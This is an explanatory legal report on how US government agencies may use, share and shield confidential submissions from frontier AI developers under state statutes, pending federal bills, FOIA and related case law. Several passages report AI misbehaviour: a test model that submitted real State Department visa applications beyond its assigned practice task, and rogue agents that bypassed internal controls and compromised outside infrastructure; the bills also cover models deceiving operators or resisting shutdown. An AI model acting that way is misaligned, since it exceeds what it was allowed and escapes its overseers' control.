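# How Government Agencies May Use and Share Confidential Information from AI Developers

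## What AI developers tell governments in confidence

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models give governments information that they do not publish. Lawmakers usually call these companies frontier developers. Statutes require some of the information, such as a report that a model has escaped its developer's control. Developers volunteer the rest, including early access to models so that government scientists can test them. All of this non-public information is called a confidential submission, and any government body that holds one is a receiving agency, whether the developer or another agency supplied it. An official who opens a submission has to know who may read it, for what purpose the agency may use it, and who else may have a copy.

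In the United States, how agencies may use and share a developer's information depends on which law, if any, required the developer to provide it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal system that generally requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. California already requires some reports, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and bills in Congress would create a federal duty. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

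### The kinds of submission

The most familiar submission is the incident report. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. The company had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

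A bare account of that episode reveals little. But under the October practices, developers should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the root cause. The resulting file shows which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Engineers elsewhere could use it to prevent a repeat, but Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could find it just as valuable. An attacker might too, if the weakness has not been fixed. If the model was already in public use, the logs may also contain what users typed.

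How much of this reaches the government depends on what the law requires developers to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short statement describing it, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, would also require any known or suspected attacker, attack method, system vulnerability and safeguard failure. A developer could meet California's requirements in a page, but the federal report, if Congress ever requires it, would often contain details that could help someone attack the system.

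Developers also report on risks from models that only their own staff use. A company typically has its strongest model for some time before customers do, and may use it to write code or run research with wide access to internal systems. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, normally every three months. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

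An incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026 suggests what such a summary might have to discuss. The company said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to Merken and Scarcella. A developer assessing whether a newer model could do the same would have to describe what that model can do and where the company's monitoring has gaps. The model's capabilities would interest rivals because they reveal an unreleased product, while the gaps in monitoring are sensitive for security reasons.

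A third kind of submission is the full text of a document that the public sees only in part. Large developers in California must publish a frontier AI framework (their written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), but may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If a company redacts the pages on how it guards its model weights, the learned numerical parameters that are enough to copy and run a model, readers of the public version learn that something is missing and, as far as secrecy permits, why. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the missing pages for five years, but California does not collect them. Another House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the developer to send the unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. It would also let a developer delay publishing its report on a new model if, for security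 reasons, it first deploys the model under confidentiality obligations. The developer would still have to give Commerce the report at once, so officials would have it before the public saw any version.

Auditors' reports are a fourth kind of information. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the state will receive only the redacted report. The FRONTIER Act would go further, requiring the very largest companies to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by Commerce, and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, setting out any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness"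 in the control of catastrophic risk. The developer would have no chance to edit this report before the government read it, whereas it writes its own incident reports and can choose their wording.

The bill is less clear about the ordinary yearly compliance audit, which would apply to a wider group of companies. One subsection gives Commerce and the Attorney General a redacted copy. But another requires developers to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which, read literally, includes the audit report. A drafter would want to specify which rule prevails.

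A developer also discloses confidential information when it gives an agency access to a model, even if it hands over no documents. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which could have let a skilled attacker take control of systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. Until OpenAI fixed the flaws, an attacker could have used those findings. Results from tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could also be misused, and the problems they reveal have no simple fix. Testers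 can do much of this work through an interface without holding the model's weights. An agency that does hold the weights has the product itself, and if a thief copies them, the developer cannot get the copy back.

### Who receives what

The agency that receives developers' reports differs by state. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes incident reports and internal-use summaries through its online portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives this role to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, incident reports and redacted audits will go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For internal-use summaries, the Illinois Senate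 GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists only the emergency management agency as a recipient. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law or arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What developers or auditors submit | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
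| California SB 53 | In force | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incident reports | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Incident reports; redacted audit reports | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
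| Illinois SB 315 | As above | Internal-use risk summaries | Emergency management agency |
| Agreements with CAISI | Voluntary | Access to models for testing | CAISI |
| Federal incident practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Reports of incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Bill | Reports of incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses | Secretary of Commerce |
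| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Unredacted copies of published documents | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill | Assessors' reports on very large developers | Under Secretary in full; US Attorney General on request; state attorneys general who opt in |

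The choice of recipient matters because an emergency office responds to danger, while much of an attorney general's job is bringing lawsuits. California sends the report to its emergency office and leaves penalties to the Attorney General, who may or may not see it. Illinois will deliver the report to both offices on the first day.

The public receives very little of this information. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) listed the limited visibility of these reports as one of the law's shortcomings. Californians will get an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated incident information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions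 Code*.

### The two federal bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to write regulations identifying the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Only those developers would have to file reports, and the bill sets no threshold of computing power or revenue for identifying them. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model could also be covered if the Secretary determines that its changes make the model capable of posing such risks.

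The reporting requirement in H.R. 9477 is broad. It covers theft of model weights, attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success, and behaviour in which a model tries to deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Developers would also have to report some capabilities even if no incident had occurred, such as a model's ability to seriously help attackers against critical infrastructure, or to speed up AI research, unprompted, in ways with serious security implications. Near misses count if only luck, or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Commerce Department would therefore hold much more sensitive material than California does, and would hold it earlier.

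The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered topics from frontier safety to job forecasts and liquid cooling. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

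Several things changed on the way. In the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would have received incident reports and audits. The FRONTIER Act names a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead. A separate Obernolte bill would write CAISI into law, and the House Science Committee advanced it in June, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft also drew one line for large developers, at $500 million in revenue, where the bill has three tiers:

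- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must in addition publish a safety framework, submit internal-use summaries and undergo yearly compliance audits.
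- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed assessor.

Neither bill is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act would also disturb the state arrangements, because it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. This preemption of state law has no end date in the bill, although it would have expired after three years under the draft. H.R. 9477 has no preemption clause.

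### Secrecy from the public and limits on use

The two bills also protect developers against different things. A company might tell the Commerce Department, in confidence, that a safeguard it had advertised did not work for six weeks. A secrecy rule would keep the report from outsiders, such as a journalist or competitor who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that gives the public access to government records. But the rule would not restrict how the officials who hold the report use it. The Federal Trade Commission may pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems by concealing known weaknesses, as Merken and Scarcella explain. If the commission lawfully received the report, a FOIA exemption alone would not stop it from opening a case.

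A use restriction limits the purposes for which an agency may use information it lawfully holds, whether or not anyone else can see it. A confidentiality rule limits who can see the information, and either rule can apply without the other. A government could publish a report and still be barred from citing it in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it, or it could keep a report secret and use it as the basis for a prosecution.

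H.R. 9477 exempts submissions from public disclosure. It also keeps a report out of evidence in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings against the developer that filed it, and bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Exceptions include using a report to respond to a danger to public safety, and a government may still prove a violation with information it obtained independently. An agency that receives the information from Commerce is bound by the same limits.

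The FRONTIER Act mainly controls who sees a submission. The Under Secretary must restrict incident reports and internal-use summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". That restriction does not govern how they use the documents, and nothing in the bill stops an enforcement lawyer from relying on a report. The bill's express FOIA exemption covers assessors' reports and their supporting material but does not mention incident reports. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

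California's SB 53, the only one of the three state statutes already in force, resembles the FRONTIER Act in this respect. It withholds incident reports from the public and applies a need-to-know rule to internal-use summaries, but it contains no use restriction. A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, and the statute does not prevent the Attorney General from using the developer's incident report to prove the violation.

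## Identifying the law that protects a submission

An official who receives a submission first needs to know why the developer sent it, because the reason determines which protections apply. A statute may have required the developer to report the information, a contract may have required the developer to share it, or the developer may have volunteered it. A confidentiality clause in a statute usually covers only information submitted under that statute, and a contractual promise binds only the agency that made it. Protection for volunteered information depends on general federal law, mainly the Trade Secrets Act and the exemptions in FOIA.

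A single submission can mix required and voluntary material. Suppose a developer files a legally required report and attaches an unsolicited memo about a different product. The clause that protects the report may not cover the memo. A careful lawyer would send the two separately, state the legal basis for each, and mark the passages that the company keeps private. Because no general federal reporting duty exists yet, much of the safety information that developers give federal agencies is voluntary or contractual, so the general confidentiality rules matter a great deal.

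Those rules control disclosure, and none of them generally bars an agency from using the information internally.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, covers trade secrets as well as a company's processes, operations, style of work and apparatus, and figures on its income and spending. Model weights and training methods would fall within that list, and an account of how a company monitors its models probably would too. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and mandatory removal from their job.

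Prosecutors must show that the employee knew a law, regulation or official policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. An official who releases a report after honestly misreading the rules has therefore probably not committed this crime. The Act also covers only federal officers and employees and a few others, such as private-sector staff formally assigned to an agency. It does not cover ordinary contractors, so an agency that hires an outside firm to test a model should write confidentiality duties into the firm's contract.

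The main exception is for disclosures "authorized by law", a phrase that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities, which it had to file as a federal contractor. Labor Department regulations allowed the release, but the Court held that they did not count as "law" for this exception. A regulation counts only if Congress gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the required procedures, which usually include public notice and comment.

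Under *Chrysler*, an agency can authorise disclosure through a properly made regulation, but not through an internal memo. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary make regulations, after notice and comment, on sending reports to state attorneys general. An employee who followed those regulations would be acting with legal authority. H.R. 9477 would directly authorise Commerce to share reports with other agencies.

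The Court also held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because the Act is a criminal statute. The company can instead use the general law on judicial review of agencies to ask a court to set aside the agency's decision to release the information, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. A 1987 executive order helps companies sue in time by generally requiring agencies to notify a business, and hear its objections, before releasing its confidential commercial information.

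The Trade Secrets Act does not address an agency's own use of the information it receives. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that the Act gave a pesticide maker no assurance against an agency's internal use of the company's data, even when the agency was considering a competitor's application.

### What FOIA lets an agency withhold

An agency must release records requested under FOIA unless an exemption applies. The exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, as the Court also held in *Chrysler*. For business information, the obligation to withhold comes from the Trade Secrets Act. A federal appeals court held in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) that the Act covers at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4, so an official generally cannot choose to release material that Exemption 4 covers.

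**Exemption 4** covers business information, which includes trade secrets and, separately, commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person" and that is privileged or confidential. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, courts define trade secrets narrowly under this exemption. The information must be a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used in making a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington held that facts about an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they did not concern how the manufacturer made it.

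On that reasoning, a training method is a trade secret, but a test result showing what the finished model can do may not be. It would then need protection as confidential commercial information, a much larger category.

The Supreme Court made that protection easier to get in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual stores received in food-stamp payments. Under the old test, the outcome would have depended on whether release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. It held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

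The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The Justice Department says it is not, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019). The department treats privately held information as confidential even without an assurance, unless the agency had indicated that it would publish the information. A statement on an agency's reporting form that reports are confidential therefore strengthens a later claim to Exemption 4, while a warning that the agency may publish them weakens it.

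Courts used to apply different Exemption 4 tests to required and voluntary submissions, according to training slides from the Department of Justice. *Argus Leader* replaced them with a single test, so a report that the law required a developer to submit is no longer harder to protect under Exemption 4 than a voluntary one. The distinction still matters for other protections.

Other parts of FOIA limit the exemption. An agency must release any portion of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which the practitioner guide Briefing Papers (2022) lists among the main recent changes to this area of law, allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the interests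 Exemption 4 protects are the submitter's commercial or financial interests. Commerce might therefore have to explain how publishing a particular passage would hurt the developer, although it could argue that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits publication.

Exemption 4 requires that information come from a "person," a term that includes corporations but not the federal government. When CAISI's own testers find a security flaw, the finding is the government's work, so Exemption 4 covers it only to the extent that it would reveal what the developer supplied. But if an agency tests a model under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies, federal law lets the agency protect commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them.

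If testers only query a model through the developer's interface, the agency never holds the model's weights, so a requester could ask for the testers' notes and saved outputs but not for the weights.

**Exemption 1** covers records that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A developer cannot invoke it by marking its own report "secret". Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, an authorised official had to find that the government owned, produced or controlled the information, that it fell within a listed category, and that its release could damage national security. Test results on biological weapons might qualify, but a routine account of a software failure probably would not. Officials who have clearance and need a classified record can still use it.

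**Exemption 3** covers information protected by another statute. That statute must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or identify particular types of material to be withheld. Under a requirement Congress added in October 2009, any statute enacted since then must also specifically cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3. If a new AI law meets these conditions, Commerce can withhold the covered information without proving that it is commercial or that the company kept it private.

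**Exemption 7: law-enforcement records.** This exemption covers records compiled for law enforcement, but only if their release would cause one of several listed harms, such as interfering with a case, exposing a confidential source or endangering someone's life. A safety report in CAISI's files would not ordinarily qualify, but it could if investigators later added it to a case file. The Supreme Court held in *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989) that the exemption can cover records the government first gathered for another purpose.

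### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The federal government has already used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require some AI developers to report to it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models with both civilian and military uses. They had to report how they trained the models and secured the training, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them behave dangerously.

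The order relied on the Defense Production Act but did not specify a section. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the main authority was probably section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce said publicly that it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but by July it had not published the detailed requirements.

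This was an unusual use of the section. Commerce had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, but Executive Order 14110 required reports on an "ongoing basis". Republican officials and some industry groups argued that the Act concerned production and could not support safety rules. Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the order legally weak, partly because the Act defines national defence very broadly, but they also thought that using the Act aggressively in peacetime raised concerns about executive overreach.

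Section 705 has its own confidentiality clause. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the President deems the information confidential, the government may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully violates the clause faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The company does not have to prove competitive harm or that the information is commercial. But the clause covers only publication and disclosure, so it would not by itself prevent Commerce from using a report in its own work.

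President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement. The confidentiality clause applies to information obtained under section 705, so the revocation did not by itself remove protection from reports companies had already filed. Any new programme would depend on section 705 being in force, and the six-year renewal in effect when Bullock and colleagues wrote ran only to September 2025.

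### When breaking a promise becomes a taking

If the government breaks a promise of confidentiality, a company that relied on the promise may be entitled to money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data in order to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to consider it when competitors applied for registrations. The Court looked at what the law had promised when Monsanto made each submission:

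- Before October 1972, the pesticide statute contained no promise of confidentiality. Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy, and the Trade Secrets Act did not supply the missing promise.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute let companies mark information as trade secrets and guaranteed its confidentiality. If the EPA disclosed that information, or used it for a competitor's benefit without the company's consent, it could be taking property.
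- After September 1978, the statute told companies how the EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for registration and had no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not get an order stopping the disclosure, because it could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation would do little to help a developer whose model weights had leaked.

The wording of the promise therefore matters to AI developers. A signed commitment by CAISI to keep a training method secret would support a claim much better than a general belief that agencies are discreet. A law that expressly provides for sharing would make a claim harder. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, so a developer would have difficulty arguing later that it expected only Commerce to see them.

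*Monsanto* also protects property, not reputation. A report that a company ignored a warning for three weeks may badly damage its reputation without containing a trade secret. The Court was concerned with disclosure and with use that helped competitors. If a report does contain a trade secret, a regulator that reads it to investigate the company does not destroy the secret's commercial value in the same way.

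Developers would have a counterargument if a law required them to surrender trade secrets before selling a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated permission to sell dangerous pesticides as a valuable government benefit that a company might have to give something up to get, but it refused to treat permission to sell raisins that way. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide or more like raisins.

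### The confidentiality clauses in the two bills

H.R. 9477 and the FRONTIER Act would add specific protections to these general rules. H.R. 9477 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). PolicyRisk recorded that two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined the bill's Republican sponsor in August.

H.R. 9477 has the simpler rule, a blanket exemption for submissions. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the exemption cites the Exemption 3 paragraph, as required since 2009. Commerce could withhold a whole report, including details that would not qualify as commercial information. The bill also bars disclosure under state and local public-records laws, which would matter if a state agency obtained a copy.

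The exemption's coverage is less certain for records that Commerce demands while enforcing the law. The bill would let the Secretary inspect a developer's books and subpoena documents, but the exemption applies to information "submitted" under the section. A company that hands over internal emails in response to a subpoena has arguably submitted them. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding "or obtained" after "submitted".

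The bill also preserves legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from its opponents in a lawsuit. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. If a developer sent an agency a lawyer's analysis of why a safeguard failed today, people suing the developer over the incident could probably demand a copy. Under H.R. 9477, sending the analysis to Commerce would not waive the privilege or any trade-secret protection.

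The FRONTIER Act has no privilege clause, and its FOIA exemption is narrower. In the U.S. House text, the exemption covers only assessment materials under section 5. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted copies of published documents fall under section 4, which has no such exemption. Section 4's confidential reporting channel and need-to-know rule do not expressly exempt anything from FOIA.

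Even the section 5 exemption has gaps. Read literally, it covers materials disclosed to the Under Secretary but not the unredacted assessment that the Attorney General may also demand. It also cites FOIA as a whole, although FOIA requires new secrecy laws to cite the Exemption 3 paragraph. Appeals courts have disagreed about how much such an omission matters. In cases about federal gun-tracing data, one court gave effect to a secrecy law that lacked the citation (*Everytown v. ATF*, 2020), while another enforced the requirement (*Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice*, 2021). The case for giving effect to the FRONTIER Act is stronger than it was for the gun law, because the Act expressly exempts the material from FOIA. Adding the paragraph number would avoid the dispute.

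### Whether Exemption 4 would protect incident reports

Without a clause that specifically protects them, incident reports under the FRONTIER Act would depend mainly on Exemption 4. A developer's report would easily meet two of the exemption's conditions. The information comes from a person, and it is likely to be confidential if the company has kept it private, especially since the bill requires a confidential reporting channel.

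The harder condition to meet is that the information must be commercial. A nuclear power case, *Critical Mass*, helps developers here. In 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington held that health and safety reports about nuclear plants were commercial, partly because disclosure could materially affect the utilities' fortunes. According to the Department of Justice, the full court later vacated the decision on other grounds but agreed on this point. In a 2018 case, a lower court also treated a description of a company's regulatory compliance programme as commercial. An AI developer's account of how its monitoring failed is similar to both kinds of document.

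A 2023 decision weakens the argument. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, the government wanted to withhold the names of contractors involved in its supply of an execution drug. The same appeals court held that information does not qualify for protection just because releasing it would cause commercial harm. The information itself must be commercial in nature or have a commercial function, and the government had not shown that the names met this test. Commerce therefore could not protect an incident report merely by saying that the developer would lose customers if the report were published.

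Some parts of a report would probably be easier to protect than others. A description of the model's architecture, the company's monitoring software or an unreleased product is commercial information. The date of an accident and the number of people injured are much less commercial, and Commerce might have to release them if it could separate them from the rest. Reports from members of the public, which the bill also allows, would be even harder to protect, because a user's description of what a chatbot did may not be commercial at all.

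Information that is dangerous but not commercial is harder to withhold. Suppose a report explains how a user got a model to give instructions for making a pathogen. The best reason to withhold the explanation is public safety, but FOIA has no general exemption for that. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold some security-sensitive records. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives stored at a naval base. To withhold the explanation, Commerce would have to classify it, show that it belonged to a law-enforcement file, or persuade a court that it was also confidential business information.

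Exemption 4 would therefore protect much of a typical incident report, but less predictably than H.R. 9477 would. Congress could fill the gap by extending the FRONTIER Act's exemption to section 4 and citing the right paragraph of FOIA. It would also need a separate rule for copies held by states, because FOIA applies only to federal agencies.

### Matching the submission to its protection

| Submission | Main protection from disclosure | What remains open |
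|---|---|---|
| Voluntary incident report to a federal agency | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Dangerous details that are not commercial; possible loss of legal privilege |
| Model weights or documents supplied under a CAISI agreement | The agreement, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Limits on use, unless the agreement sets them |
| CAISI's own test findings | Exemption 4 where they reveal the developer's information; the research-agreement statute if it applies | Other findings, unless the government classifies them |
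| Reports collected under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Section 705's confidentiality clause | The President may lift protection in the interest of national defence |
| Incident report to California under SB 53 | SB 53's exemption from the state records law | FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act do not bind state officials |
| Report under H.R. 9477, if enacted | Exemption 3; privilege preserved | Whether records obtained by subpoena count as "submitted" |
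| Incident report or internal-use summary under the FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Need-to-know limits, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Non-commercial details; copies held by states |
| Unredacted copy of a published document under the FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Passages redacted only for public safety |
| Licensed assessor's report under the FRONTIER Act, if enacted | The bill's own FOIA exemption | The missing citation; the Justice Department's copy |
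| Any federal submission that the government properly classifies | Exemption 1 | Use by officials with clearance |
| Any federal submission in a law-enforcement file | Exemption 7, if release would cause a listed harm | Use in the investigation itself |

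## Deciding whether a report may be used against its developer

An agency may ordinarily use a report against the company that wrote it, unless a statute or contract limits that use. H.R. 9477 would impose such a limit, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

### Parallel investigations and *Kordel*

The leading case on the ordinary rule is *United States v. Kordel*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. The Food and Drug Administration had sued to seize two products from a Detroit company and sent it written questions as part of that civil case. Before the company replied, the agency warned it that a criminal prosecution was also possible. The company asked the judge to postpone the questions, but the judge refused, and a vice-president answered them. The government later prosecuted him and the company's president. The Court assumed that the answers had given prosecutors evidence or leads, but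 still found no violation of the two men's rights. It reasoned that making an agency choose between a civil case and a criminal one would cripple enforcement.

The company could not invoke the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, because the privilege protects people and not corporations. The vice-president could have refused to answer, but the company would then have had to appoint someone else to answer on its behalf. A frontier developer likewise could not refuse to file a compulsory incident report on the ground that the report would incriminate the company.

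Under *Kordel*, the result might differ if the government brings a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or fails to tell the defendant that it is considering prosecution. Courts have applied this exception narrowly. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), securities regulators had shared evidence with prosecutors who did not reveal their involvement. A federal appeals court found no deceit, partly because the regulators' standard form had warned witnesses that prosecutors might receive what they said. But in *United States v. Scrushy* (2005), a trial court in Alabama excluded an executive's testimony after prosecutors had quietly shaped a regulator's questions.

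An agency that wants to keep the option to prosecute should therefore print a similar warning on its incident form. Developers who read the warning will probably write more guarded reports.

### The FRONTIER Act's enforcement route

Because the FRONTIER Act has no use restriction, *Kordel* would govern reports filed under it. The bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

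The bill would require large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so a developer that honestly reports an incident could be admitting a violation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to using software to monitor every AI agent with internet access, then reports that the monitor was switched off for six weeks. The US Attorney General could offer the report as evidence of a 42-day violation and seek up to $1 million for each day, or $42 million in total.

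The Attorney General's access to that report is less clear than the power to sue. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Attorney General access to audit and assessment reports. It expressly provides for incident reports to go to state attorneys general who opt in, but not to the Justice Department. A state official could therefore hold a report that the federal official enforcing the same section has no express right to see.

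In practice, the Justice Department could probably get the report. The bill's need-to-know rule is not limited to Commerce staff, and a lawyer enforcing the section plausibly needs to know. Law enforcement would also receive some reports directly. A developer would have 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency to any incident that is about to put someone's life or physical safety in serious danger, and the bill does not limit what that agency does with the information.

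### What H.R. 9477 would forbid

H.R. 9477 departs from the ordinary rule in section 2(d)(4), which contains two prohibitions.

Subparagraph (A) protects documents. Nobody could put a report in evidence, obtain it through discovery (in which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other) or otherwise use it in any civil action, criminal action or administrative proceeding against the developer that filed it. The subparagraph's heading mentions only civil and administrative cases, but its text includes criminal ones, and courts follow the text when the two differ. The rule would bind private plaintiffs as well as governments, so a person injured by a model could sue the developer but could not demand a copy of the report it filed with Commerce.

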